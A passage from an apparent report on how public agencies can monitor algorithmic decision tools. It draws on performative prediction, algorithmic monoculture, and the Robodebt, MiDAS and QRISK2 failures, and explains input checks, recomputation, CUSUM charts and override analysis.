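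Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a biased coin, but it also applies to jobseekers. Suppose one group has a 70% chance of finding work without the tool and another has a 30% chance. Suppose also that caseworkers put more effort into people the tool rates as likely to find work, so that every ten points a prediction is above or below 50% raises or lowers the person's real chance by two points.

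| Version of the model | Predictions | Share who then find work |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% and 30% | 74% and 26% |
| Second | 74% and 26% | 74.8% and 25.2% |
| After many retrainings | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% |

Eventually the predictions are exactly right and retraining changes nothing. But the tool has left the weaker group five percentage points worse off, and the agency can't see this in its new data because the tool influenced every case. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares such a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, who hears only agreement.

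Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down like this if the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If the data respond more strongly, each new version may shift them so much that the next one has to change again.

Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Miller and colleagues prove that a stable model can be the worst one available when each model is judged on the data its own use would produce. The best model by that standard is called performatively optimal. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), it is much harder to find than a stable one because an agency would have to know how the data would change under models it has never used. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) offers a way to reach a stable model with far fewer trial versions. That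 would save money, but the agency would still have to check whether the stable model was accurate.

The optimal model, meaning the one with the lowest prediction error, may still be bad for the people it scores. In the jobseeker example, the lowest average squared error comes from predicting about 83% and 17%. These predictions are exaggerated, but they push the real chances to about 77% and 23%, and outcomes are easier to predict when their chances are further from 50%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a later survey with the same main title, call this steering, as opposed to learning. An agency that judged tools only by accuracy could favor one that widens the gap between the two groups.

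### When many agencies buy the same tool

Each loop so far has involved one agency. When several agencies use the same tool or very similar ones, researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. They worry that the same people will be wrongly rejected or flagged by every agency, as could happen if the agencies shared a list of suspects.

Suppose three agencies each wrongly flag 10% of honest people. This is what happens to 1,000 honest people who deal with all three:

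| Wrong flags per person | Three independent tools | One shared tool using the same data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 900 |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 100 |

Both cases produce 300 wrong flags. With a shared tool, fewer people get any flag, but the number who get three rises from one to 100. The shared tool is worse overall if three flags do more than three times the harm of one, which is plausible when one agency's suspicion seems to confirm another's.

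The best evidence of this comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics. The vendor scored applicants on how they played online games and recommended whether to consider them. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Some employers used exactly the same model, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by the others that used it.

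Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every model to check whether these people had just applied for unsuitable jobs. Each applicant would have received at least one recommendation. But applicants would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent. The study didn't test whether the scores predict good work, so it can't show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes. It also covers only one vendor, and benefit agencies may use such tools differently from employers.

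Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is overstated. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will be left without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. Sharing one only changes which ten. They accept that this doesn't hold if every employer hires anyone above a fixed score, because the number of jobs then depends on the scores.

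Some government tools allocate a fixed number of housing places or training courses, while others flag possible fraud, where the number of people flagged can rise or fall with the scores. This argument applies to the first kind but not the second. Even with fixed places, a shared tool could keep leaving out the same person in one programme after another.

Other theoretical work on hiring is mixed. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that in earlier models, firms sharing an accurate algorithm may hire weaker people than firms using separate, less accurate methods, though applicants may be better off on average. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from its own model that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Average or overall welfare can be high even if a small group loses every time.

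A practical advantage of a shared tool, as Hedden and Raghavan also point out, is that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when one algorithm produces all the results. A single repair could then help people in every agency that uses it. Hedden and Raghavan's main reservation about monoculture is that separate algorithms bring more varied information to the choice of candidates and try out more kinds of people. Combining several algorithms into one could solve this, though they are unsure whether it is practical.

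Selective labels are a worse problem when cities use the same tool, because any type of claim the tool doesn't select for review goes unchecked in all of them. Pooling their records won't reveal the errors in those claims. A city with a different tool might review them and discover that many are wrong.

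## Why did some failures stay undetected for years?

Allegheny's hotline used faulty scores for about two and a half years, and other agencies have taken longer to stop a fault. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from people who had been on welfare, Michigan's MiDAS system accused unemployed people of fraud, and a heart-risk calculator called QRISK2 gave English family doctors wrong percentages. Only QRISK2 was a recommender system. Robodebt automated the decision that someone owed a debt, and MiDAS made the decision with no human involvement in about two-thirds of the fraud cases that Michigan later reviewed. These two cases therefore provide little evidence of how officials treat bad advice, but inquiries and reviews documented how their faults were discovered.

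| | Robodebt | MiDAS | QRISK2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault began | Pilots in 2015, automated notices from July 2016 | October 2013 | 2009 |
| Earliest known signal | Legal advice in 2014, then tribunal decisions from 2016 | Fraud findings that failed on appeal | On-screen warnings, some months before May 2016 |
| Who had the signal | The government and the tribunal | The agency and the appeal judges | The supplier and doctors |
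| Who finally acted | The government, when it faced a court case | The agency | The supplier, on the regulator's orders |
| Fault stopped | November 2019 | August 2015 | May 2016 |
| Known scale | 381,000 people | 43,928 fraud findings reversed | 260,000 to 270,000 patients |

### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but Robodebt estimated those earnings by dividing the tax office's annual figure equally across the year's fortnights. This method is called income averaging.

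Suppose a hypothetical benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. A woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The software averages her wages over all 26 fortnights, so she seems to have earned A$1,000 in each, which would reduce her benefit to A$100. It therefore bills her A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total. She owes nothing, although the tax office's figure for her yearly income was right.

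The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found in its July 2023 report that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. Lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method would not be legal, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

From 2016, people also began winning cases at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which can overturn government decisions. The Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging in the circumstances (The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*). The department lost on this point in about four out of five cases.

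In an April 2017 report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, recommended that the department reassess debts, write clearer notices, evaluate the scheme before expanding it, and tell people that it would average their income if they didn't enter their own figures. These changes would have made debts easier to contest but left averaging in place. The Royal Commission later criticised the Ombudsman's office too, as Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes.

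The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, when it agreed to Federal Court orders declaring the method unlawful. By then, the scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

### MiDAS

From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let MiDAS decide fraud cases without human backup, according to Government Technology. The software also checked claims dating back to 2007. State law set penalties of 400%, so a false finding could cost someone several times the disputed benefit.

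Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, pressed the state to check the findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) puts the number of fraud cases that the system flagged at 53,633. The state first reviewed 22,427 of them and concluded that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud, a count given in Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). It completed a wider review in August 2017, with these results from SBAM, a Michigan small-business association:

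| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The often-quoted figure of 93% is therefore too high for the system as a whole. If the first 22,427 cases are among the 40,195, about 74% of the remaining computer-only findings were wrong. Findings that involved an investigator were wrong about half as often as those the computer made alone. The investigators may have caught some of the errors, or the agency may have sent them cases with stronger evidence. Either way, they let many false accusations stand.

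A lawsuit also revealed that MiDAS had reassessed claims from the six years before its launch. A state lawyer disclosed this at a hearing in a case that the lawyer Jennifer Lord brought in 2015 on behalf of people the agency had accused of fraud, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. A separate federal suit was settled in February 2017. The state says the settlement codified practices it had adopted after ending automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

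Ending those decisions did not clear anyone already accused. The first review results came out 16 months later, and the agency took two years to finish reviewing cases. It then refunded $20.8 million.

### QRISK2

QRISK2 estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, which helps a doctor decide whether to offer a statin. The software company TPP built the calculator into SystmOne, its medical records system. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's explanation that some clinical codes were missing from the tool before the company integrated it, and that errors then arose when TPP translated QRISK2's codes into the different ones used by SystmOne.

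The fault appeared only when the calculator was filled in automatically from the medical record. A doctor who cleared the form and typed in the same patient's details got the right answer, and so did anyone who used the online version. Geddes explains this in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the affected practices, and warns that scores given since 2009 may have been inaccurate.

Most of the errors were small, but a small error matters if it moves a patient across a treatment threshold. The official threshold for offering statins was a 20% risk until 2014, when it fell to 10%. If the software showed 8% for a patient whose true risk was 12%, the error would have made no difference to treatment before 2014, but afterwards the patient might have gone without a statin.

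NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) says that TPP identified the error in April 2016, but not how. Minutes of a private board meeting that July, published as NHS England's *Board meeting held in private* (2019), redact the details. In Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, doctors' leaders said pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before TPP disabled the tool. But TPP said in a statement to Pulse that it had responded "immediately".

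The medicines regulator, the MHRA, acted quickly once it was involved. Someone contacted it on 26 April, and it wrote to practices on 11 May, according to Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016). It also ordered TPP to switch the calculator off, and by 9 June it had confirmed a repair (MHRA, 2016). The estimate of 260,000 to 270,000 affected patients seems to come from multiplying about 2,600 practices by roughly 100 patients each, so it is approximate.

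### Were there no warnings, or did nobody act on them?

The fault in QRISK2 came closest to giving no warning. A doctor couldn't recognise it from a patient's later health. About eight in every 100 patients with a score of 8% should have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, so a heart attack in one of them doesn't prove that the score was wrong. But anyone who entered a few dozen patients both ways could have seen that the results differed. For most of the seven years, either nobody made this comparison or nobody passed the result to someone who could act on it.

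In Australia, the tribunal's decisions already contained the evidence. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that her branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. That is fewer than 33 per employee per year, though the employees had other work. She also said she had not read the legal advice from 2014.

Her defence has some merit, because decisions about averaging were rare. Even if all 545 had come in a single year, they would have made up only about 4% of the total, so someone reading a few at random could easily have missed the pattern. But a clerk who recorded the reason for each defeat would have found it without anyone having to read every decision.

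But poor record-keeping can explain only the early part of the delay. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, yet the government kept it going for almost three more years, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. In February 2017 an employee named Taylor emailed the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, about a "very dramatic change" in how staff calculated debts. Taylor was worried that others were misleading Campbell about the scheme, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Senior officials may not all have understood the fault, but they had ample reason to ask about it. The Royal Commissioner found it remarkable how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was legal, in a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

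The government did commission one technical check. Also in February 2017, Data61, part of the national science agency, began a report on the accuracy of the tax office's data. The Royal Commission considered the report of limited use because the data supplied to Data61 contained an accidental error. Even without that error, the report might not have exposed the false debts. The woman in the example received a false debt from a correct tax record, so finding the tax data accurate could have reassured managers while the debts remained wrong.

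The warnings were easier to dismiss because the scheme brought in money. The government had announced it as a budget measure and expected to recover A$1.5 billion. Every false debt that someone paid, including the A$5,200 in the example, counted towards that total. In January 2017, with A$300 million recovered, there was talk of extending the method to old-age and disability pensions. A Senate committee later saw a conflict of interest, because the department collected more when people found it harder to prove their real income.

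It is harder to say when the managers of MiDAS knew about its faults. They stopped the automatic decisions well before any review had published an error rate, which suggests they had recognised a problem by the summer of 2015. They were much slower to look for the people the system had harmed, and did so under pressure from Levin. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state reassigned the agency's director in January 2017.

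### Appeals and complaints as early signals

People who received a Robodebt or MiDAS notice often knew at once that it was wrong. When people appeal, they put that knowledge on record, and an agency can count appeals long before a formal evaluation.

Michigan's auditor found in February 2016 that only 8% of appeals had ended with the fraud finding affirmed, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). An agency could object that innocent people are more likely to appeal, so the appeals exaggerate the error rate. That is true, but it is possible to work out how much difference it makes. Let *e* be the share of all findings that are wrong, and suppose that a wrongly accused person is *k* times as likely to appeal as a guilty one. If the judges always decide correctly, the share of appeals that succeed is

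*ek* / (*ek* + 1 − *e*).

If 92% of appeals succeed and innocent people are five times as likely to appeal, about 70% of all findings are wrong. If they are 20 times as likely, the figure is still 37%. For it to fall to 10%, they would have to be more than 100 times as likely. The agency could therefore have concluded from the appeals alone that something was badly wrong, even without knowing the exact error rate. The later review confirmed this. It covered people who had not appealed, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), and still reversed 70% of the findings.

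A small number of appeals is weak evidence that decisions are sound. In April 2016 the auditor found that the agency had not given people proper notice of fraud findings in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. An agency that writes unclear letters may receive few appeals and conclude that its decisions are sound. Appeals also expose few errors if the judges share the agency's mistake, as they did for years in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Appeals can't catch errors in a tool like QRISK2, because a patient who is given a wrong but plausible percentage has no reason to complain.

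Someone also has to look at appeals together, since each judge sees only one person's case at a time. Australia once had an Administrative Review Council that monitored how administrative law was applied and advised the attorney-general. Tony Abbott's government disbanded it before the tribunal began rejecting averaged debts. Crikey argues that the council could have raised the alarm. It probably could have, and its advice would have reached a minister outside the welfare department. But the government received the Ombudsman's report and carried on, so it might have ignored the council as well.

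### What better monitoring would have caught

Monitoring would have made the most difference for QRISK2. The correct calculator was available online, so TPP could have compared its own version with it before launch and after each update, without waiting to learn which patients had heart attacks. Once the company and the regulator confirmed a fault, they had no financial or political reason to defend it, and they repaired it within weeks.

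Checking a few cases would also have exposed MiDAS. Of the findings it made without human involvement, 85% were wrong, so an investigator who checked ten at random would have found eight or nine false accusations on average. The agency could have done this in the first month. It might not have stopped the automatic decisions then, since it kept penalising people while it was losing appeals. A rule requiring those decisions to end when a check found too many errors would have left less to managers' judgment.

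A similar check of Robodebt, comparing averaged income with payslips, would have shown that many debts were false. But the government already had legal advice, before the first pilot, that the method was unlawful. More monitoring inside the department would mainly have produced further warnings for people who were already disregarding them. A public count of the government's tribunal defeats might have been harder to ignore. The practice ended after a court case forced the government to defend averaging as lawful or give it up.

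Even when a fault is repaired quickly, the earlier decisions it affected still need correcting. NHS England paid practices £6.50 for each affected QRISK2 patient, using money from TPP, and gave them until 31 October 2017 to start any treatment that patients needed. TPP could list these patients because SystmOne had kept their old scores. But it calculated the new scores from current records, and by then the patients were older and some had started taking statins, so doctors often couldn't tell how much of a change in score came from the software fault.

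## Which checks can find a fault before outcomes are known?

Henderson and colleagues point out that public agencies often learn outcomes late and in batches. But agencies can check a tool's inputs and scores on the day it runs, and soon afterwards they can see what officials did with the recommendations.

Much of the best evidence on such checks comes from hospitals, where software recommends tests and drugs to doctors and logs every alert it shows them. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Two produced far too many alerts, and users reported both almost immediately. The other two made alerts disappear, and they lasted 850 days and more than three years, because a doctor who gets no alert usually has no reason to think that one is missing.

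### Checking the inputs

An input check compares the data reaching a tool with the data its developers expected, ideally before any official sees a score. Suppose a field that counts earlier reports about a family is normally zero in 60% of an agency's 1,000 weekly cases, and one week it is zero in 75%. The share always varies a little by chance. The usual size of that variation, the standard error, is

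√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5 percentage points. The jump of 15 points is nearly ten standard errors, so the agency can rule out chance in the first week. In an office with only 50 cases a week, the standard error is about seven points and the same jump could be bad luck. That office would need about a month of cases to be sure.

The agency also has to decide how large a change to investigate. If it watches 50 fields and investigates every change of more than two standard errors, chance alone will produce two or three false alarms a week. At four standard errors, chance will produce about one every six years, and the jump in the example would still be flagged. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends methods that control false alarms across many simultaneous checks.

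To find the zeros in Allegheny County's screening tool, the county would have had to compare the live data with the data used to train the model. Comparing each week with the last would not have exposed them, because they seem to have been there since the launch.

Other input checks need no statistical tests. *Cranky comments*, by Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, describes a hospital alert for low potassium that appeared by mistake when the laboratory entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (a damaged blood sample) instead of a number. After the repair, the alert appeared 474 times a week, down from 977. A rule that the field must contain a number would have caught this. A check on the average would likewise catch another agency's switch from monthly to weekly income, because the average would fall by more than three-quarters overnight.

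An input check misses values that are wrong but plausible. If a faulty query gives each family another family's history, the share of zeros stays at 60%. The check also can't distinguish a data fault from a real change in the cases. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that the two can look identical but need different responses, since a changed population may require retraining the model while a data fault requires repairing a table. It also notes that measures of how much the data has changed correlate only weakly with losses in accuracy. It proposes tests to estimate, without new outcomes, how well a model is performing and how much each repair would help.

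### Recomputing yesterday's scores

A more direct check is to rebuild a case's inputs from the original records, recalculate the score and compare it with the score the official saw. A computer can do this overnight for every case, but even a small sample is useful. If a fault affects one score in 20, comparing 100 cases will miss it less than 1% of the time.

In Allegheny County, fewer than a quarter of the displayed scores exactly matched the recomputed ones, so a check of ten referrals would probably have found seven or eight mismatches. Some would have come from legitimate changes to the records. For example, De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the person identified as the perpetrator may change after the call. An agency can avoid most of this confusion by saving a copy of the records as they stood when the tool ran. If it can't, it can check which fields differ. Changes in a family's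 circumstances are unlikely to explain repeated zeros in the live data where the records contain nonzero values.

Someone has to write the second calculation independently. If the nightly check uses the same faulty query as the tool, both will return zero and the scores will match. Recomputation also misses outdated records and poorly chosen model targets, because it only tests whether the tool processes the records as its developers intended.

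### Watching scores and recommendations

An agency can also count how many cases get each score or recommendation. This takes little work and can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for.

At Brigham and Women's, Wright and colleagues plotted how often each of 201 alerts had appeared over five years. One graph immediately looked odd because an alert recommending lead tests for two-year-olds had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011, while similar alerts for children of other ages continued normally. Someone had apparently edited the wrong rule and added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status without specifying the values to match. The software treated the empty conditions as false, so the alert stopped appearing. The hospital missed an estimated 208 alerts a day, though several could concern the same child.

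Finding the cause was much harder than spotting the gap. The staff's change log had no entry for the edit, and a software fault had damaged the automatic log. The team had to restore old backup tapes to see how the rule had changed.

Kassakian and colleagues, in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for such anomalies in 226 alert rules over five years, by eye and with statistical control charts. They found 21 possible anomalies in 8,300 alert-months, or one for every 395 months of an alert's operation, which is a manageable number to investigate.

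Gradual changes are harder to see. In November 2009, Brigham and Women's changed its internal code for the heart drug amiodarone from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated an alert that recommends yearly thyroid tests for patients on the drug. Existing patients kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but their alerts weren't due until they had taken the drug for a year, so the fault had no visible effect for the first year. After that, the number of alerts declined slowly as new patients replaced old ones. Over the whole period, the hospital lost about 29% of the alerts it should have had.

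Counting recommendations also misses errors that cancel out, such as scores that become too high for one group and too low for another. And a change in the count may be harmless or deliberate. When ICE removed the release option from its detention tool, a chart of the counts would have shown release recommendations falling to zero within a day, but it would have gone to the managers who had ordered the change.

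Research on machine learning describes the same limits. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, finds that comparing distributions does not require outcomes, but may detect changes that do not affect overall performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing methods for raising false alarms about harmless changes. An unusual distribution is therefore a reason to examine some files, but is rarely enough on its own to justify stopping the tool.

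### Running a new version silently

Before an agency replaces a tool, it can run the new version on live cases without showing officials the results. *Design and implementation of a clinical decision support tool* describes a project in American emergency departments that did this with three alerts about end-of-life care. For four weeks before the launch, the software recorded when it would have alerted staff. It would have done so 844 times in about 9,000 visits, so the team knew how much extra work to expect.

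When an old version is still in use, the agency can compare the two case by case. Here is an invented week with 1,000 cases:

| | New version flags | New version doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Old version doesn't flag | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Both versions flag 100 cases, so a chart of weekly flags would show no change, but 80 people would get a different recommendation. A reviewer can read those 80 files and judge which version is right more often, or at least whether the differences have a sensible explanation.

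Silent running, in which new code runs without showing its alerts to clinicians, would have caught one of the faults at Brigham and Women's within a day. A software upgrade that was only supposed to tidy the code more than tripled the number of alerts, and the system recommended mammograms and cholesterol tests for a healthy two-month-old boy.

The comparison can't expose a fault that both versions share, such as a misread database or a bad target. It also doesn't show how officials will react. The emergency department project checked this after launch by tracking how often the alerts appeared and asking staff why they hadn't followed a recommendation.

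### Test cases with known answers

A test case is an invented person for whom someone has worked out the right answer in advance. If a benefit has a savings limit of €6,000, useful test cases are a claimant with €5,999 and one with €6,001. The agency can run hundreds of cases every night and after every update. The expected answers have to come from the law or an independent expert, since answers copied from the program would match its output even when it is wrong.

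Brigham and Women's found the amiodarone fault using test patients, though by luck. In February 2013 one of the researchers was demonstrating the software for a study comparing several vendors' systems and chose the thyroid alert as an example. The alert didn't appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. Staff repaired it the next day.

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to make sure it hasn't broken something else. The hospital had no such process when somebody edited the lead rule. Staff would have tested the rule they meant to change and found that it worked. Trying the system on a fictional two-year-old patient with no lead test would have exposed the mistake that day.

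A test person needs a record in the same databases as everyone else, and the tool has to look it up in the usual way. QRISK2 gave the right answer when a doctor typed in a patient's details but the wrong one when the software filled them in from the medical record. A test that used the typed form would have passed for seven years.

Test cases also go out of date. A test patient on amiodarone created before November 2009 would still have had the old drug code, so the alert would have kept working for that patient while it failed for new ones. Agencies need to create new test cases regularly, with the forms and codes that staff currently use. Even then, tests only cover situations that somebody thought of.

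### Overrides and the reasons for them

Once officials start using a tool, their disagreements with it are another source of evidence. Aaron and colleagues studied the comments that doctors and nurses at Partners HealthCare, the group that includes Brigham and Women's, typed when they overrode an alert. For each of the 120 rules with at least ten comments, one reviewer checked a sample of the comments against the patients' records. The reviewer found that 62 of these rules were broken and another 13 ignored something important in the record. These 75 rules were more than a quarter of all the rules in use.

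The content of the comments was more useful than their number. Aaron and colleagues tried three ways of ranking the 120 rules so that staff could look at the worst first:

| Ranking method | Faulty rules among the top 20 |
|---|---|
| How often users commented | 8 |
| Share of comments containing angry words or punctuation | 16 |
| A model trained on comments that a person had sorted | 17 |

Picking 20 rules at random would have found about 12, so ranking by comment frequency was worse than chance. The list of angry words was almost as good as the trained model and took much less work. The hospital group decided to send the team in charge of the rules all of the previous day's comments every morning, with the angry ones highlighted.

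Reading the reasons staff give for overriding alerts can expose a fault that has existed since the launch, which tracking changes in the number of alerts cannot do. These comments can also point to the cause. An alert recommending beta blockers appeared for patients who already took one called carvedilol, because the drug database listed it in a separate class. One user had written "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" Comments can't expose missing alerts, however, because staff have no alert to comment on. This check also works only when staff know something that contradicts the tool.

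Breaking overrides down by office helps to find the cause of a change. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, reviewed about 1,500 kinds of alert from the first half of 2023. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that overrides of one alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic. A dashboard could show when and where the overrides rose, but it took interviews with users to learn why. They pointed to several causes, including the end of universal masking for COVID-19 at around that time, which meant the alert no longer fitted the workplace's rules.

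Breaking down the override rate by group of affected people can also reveal a fault. Suppose officials normally override 20% of 1,000 monthly recommendations, and a fault then doubles the rate to 40% for 100 people whose records come from another agency. The overall rate rises only to 22%, which is within normal variation, but the increase among those 100 people is five standard errors.

### Catching a small change that lasts

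A weekly check that reacts only to large jumps will miss a modest change, even if it lasts for months. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by adding up small excesses over time. Its formula is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*),

where *x*ₜ is this week's figure and *k* is a reference level somewhat above normal. Weeks above *k* push the sum up and weeks below it pull the sum down, but never below zero. The agency gets an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds a limit, *h*.

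Suppose an office handles 200 recommendations a week and normally overrides 20% of them. To detect a rise to about 26%, it sets *k* to 23, halfway between the two rates, and *h* to 8. A data fault begins in week 5.

| Week | Override rate (%) | Rate minus 23 | *S*ₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 20 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 26 | +3 | 3 |
| 6 | 25 | +2 | 5 |
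| 7 | 27 | +4 | 9 |
| 8 | 26 | +3 | 12 |

The alarm comes in week 7, the third week of the fault. A rule that triggers only when a single week's rate is three standard errors above normal would have raised no alarm, because the office's rate never reached that threshold of 28.5%.

Lowering *h* to 4 would bring the alarm forward to week 6 but cause more false alarms. With these settings, a healthy office would get a false alarm roughly every two years if *h* is 4 and once in several decades if *h* is 8. On average, the check detects a real rise to 26% after about two weeks if *h* is 4 and after a little over three if *h* is 8.

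For one office, a false alarm every two years is worth accepting to detect a fault a week sooner. But an agency that keeps 100 such charts, for different offices and groups, would get about one false alarm a week with the lower limit and one every few months with the higher limit. Staff who investigate a false alarm every week will soon stop taking alarms seriously, so the agency is probably better off with the higher limit, even if that means detecting a fault a week later.

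This chart only detects increases. To catch a fall, such as the slow loss of amiodarone alerts, the agency needs a second chart that adds up shortfalls below a reference level set lower than normal. Neither chart helps if the rate was already wrong when the agency decided what was normal.

### Planting errors to test attention

Tracking overrides shows how often officials disagree with recommendations, but not how many bad ones they accept. An agency could measure this by planting recommendations it knows are wrong. Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way. Software inserts the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. The screener then learns that the item was planted and has to examine the bag again without it.

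In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. An officer who scored one standard deviation above average on the planted images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item than an average officer.

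Planted images still overstated how well officers detected real items. Officers found 79% of the real items and a higher share of the planted ones. In earlier research at an airport, officers judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic. Detection rates also rose over the four years, perhaps because officers improved or because they had started to recognise the images.

Measuring how well one person catches errors takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per officer were enough for a rough comparison between officers, as long as the images weren't too easy. A measure that affects someone's job needs considerably more. The airport planted images in 2.9% of bags, so an officer had to examine nearly 3,500 bags to see 100 of them. At that rate, a caseworker who decides 60 cases a week would need more than a year to see 100 planted errors. An office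 of 20 such caseworkers would see 100 in three weeks, enough to estimate the share of errors the office catches to within about ten percentage points.

Testing staff with false results is harder to justify when the case concerns a real family. An airport screener's false image disappears within seconds, and nobody has to open the passenger's bag because of it. But a caseworker may phone a school because of a false high score before learning it was a test, or leave a child in danger because of a false low one.

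An agency can avoid most of this risk by using invented people or closed cases. It could mix them into a training session, or put them in the normal queue and stop each one as soon as the official records a decision. Neither is as realistic as a live case, because officials take more care when they know they are in a training session, and they can't phone an invented claimant. Staff should at least know in general that the agency runs such tests, as the airport's officers did. Officials would have less reason to look for the test cases if the agency used the results to improve the tool and the office, and not to punish individuals.

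### Who gets the alarm and who can stop the tool

A check is of little use if its result goes to someone who can't act on it. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after launch, with more than 250 participants from government, companies and universities. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), collects the problems they raised and relevant points from 87 papers. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Others said the plan for responding to an anomaly was unclear, and wanted agreed limits that would trigger a review or a correction.

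The NIST report concentrates on generative AI and lists open questions without testing any answers, but the hospital cases show why the questions matter. After a server at Brigham and Women's was restarted, it began reporting that no drug belonged to the class that includes aspirin, so the software recommended drugs in that class for heart patients who already took them. Users complained almost immediately, but the teams involved needed several weeks to find and fix the cause. At the Mayo Clinic, a panel of more than 30 experts didn't recognise the isolation alert that was being overridden more often. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended that each alert have an owner in the part of the hospital that uses it.

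It makes sense to send a government tool's alarms to a named person on the technical team and to the manager of the officials who use it. The technician can find out whether the inputs are broken, and the manager knows whether the office has changed its procedures. Neither is well placed to decide alone whether to suspend the tool if their own targets depend on it. Robodebt's managers received many warnings, but their budget depended on the scheme continuing. Somebody outside the programme, such as the agency's chief auditor, therefore needs the same alarms and the power to stop the tool.

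Some alarms are clear enough to act on automatically. If a field that is normally zero in 60% of cases is suddenly zero in all of them, the software can withhold the score and notify the official. If overrides rise slowly, the agency should investigate before stopping the tool, and it should set a deadline because an open-ended investigation can become a reason to keep using the tool. If nobody has explained the rise by the deadline, the agency should suspend the tool until someone does.

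How readily an agency should suspend a tool depends on what would replace it. A benefit office can pick claims for review at random for a week and lose little. A transplant service can't stop offering livers, so it needs an earlier version of the tool or a manual procedure that staff have practised. In either case, the agency can hide the recommendations from officials while the software keeps calculating them. The technical team can then test a repair on live cases before anyone relies on the tool again.

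## How can an agency measure errors when outcomes are late or missing?

Checks on inputs, scores and overrides can show that something has changed, but to measure how often its tool is wrong, an agency has to establish the right answer in real cases. Comparing old recommendations with the outcomes in the agency's own records gives a distorted picture, though it seems to be the easiest method.

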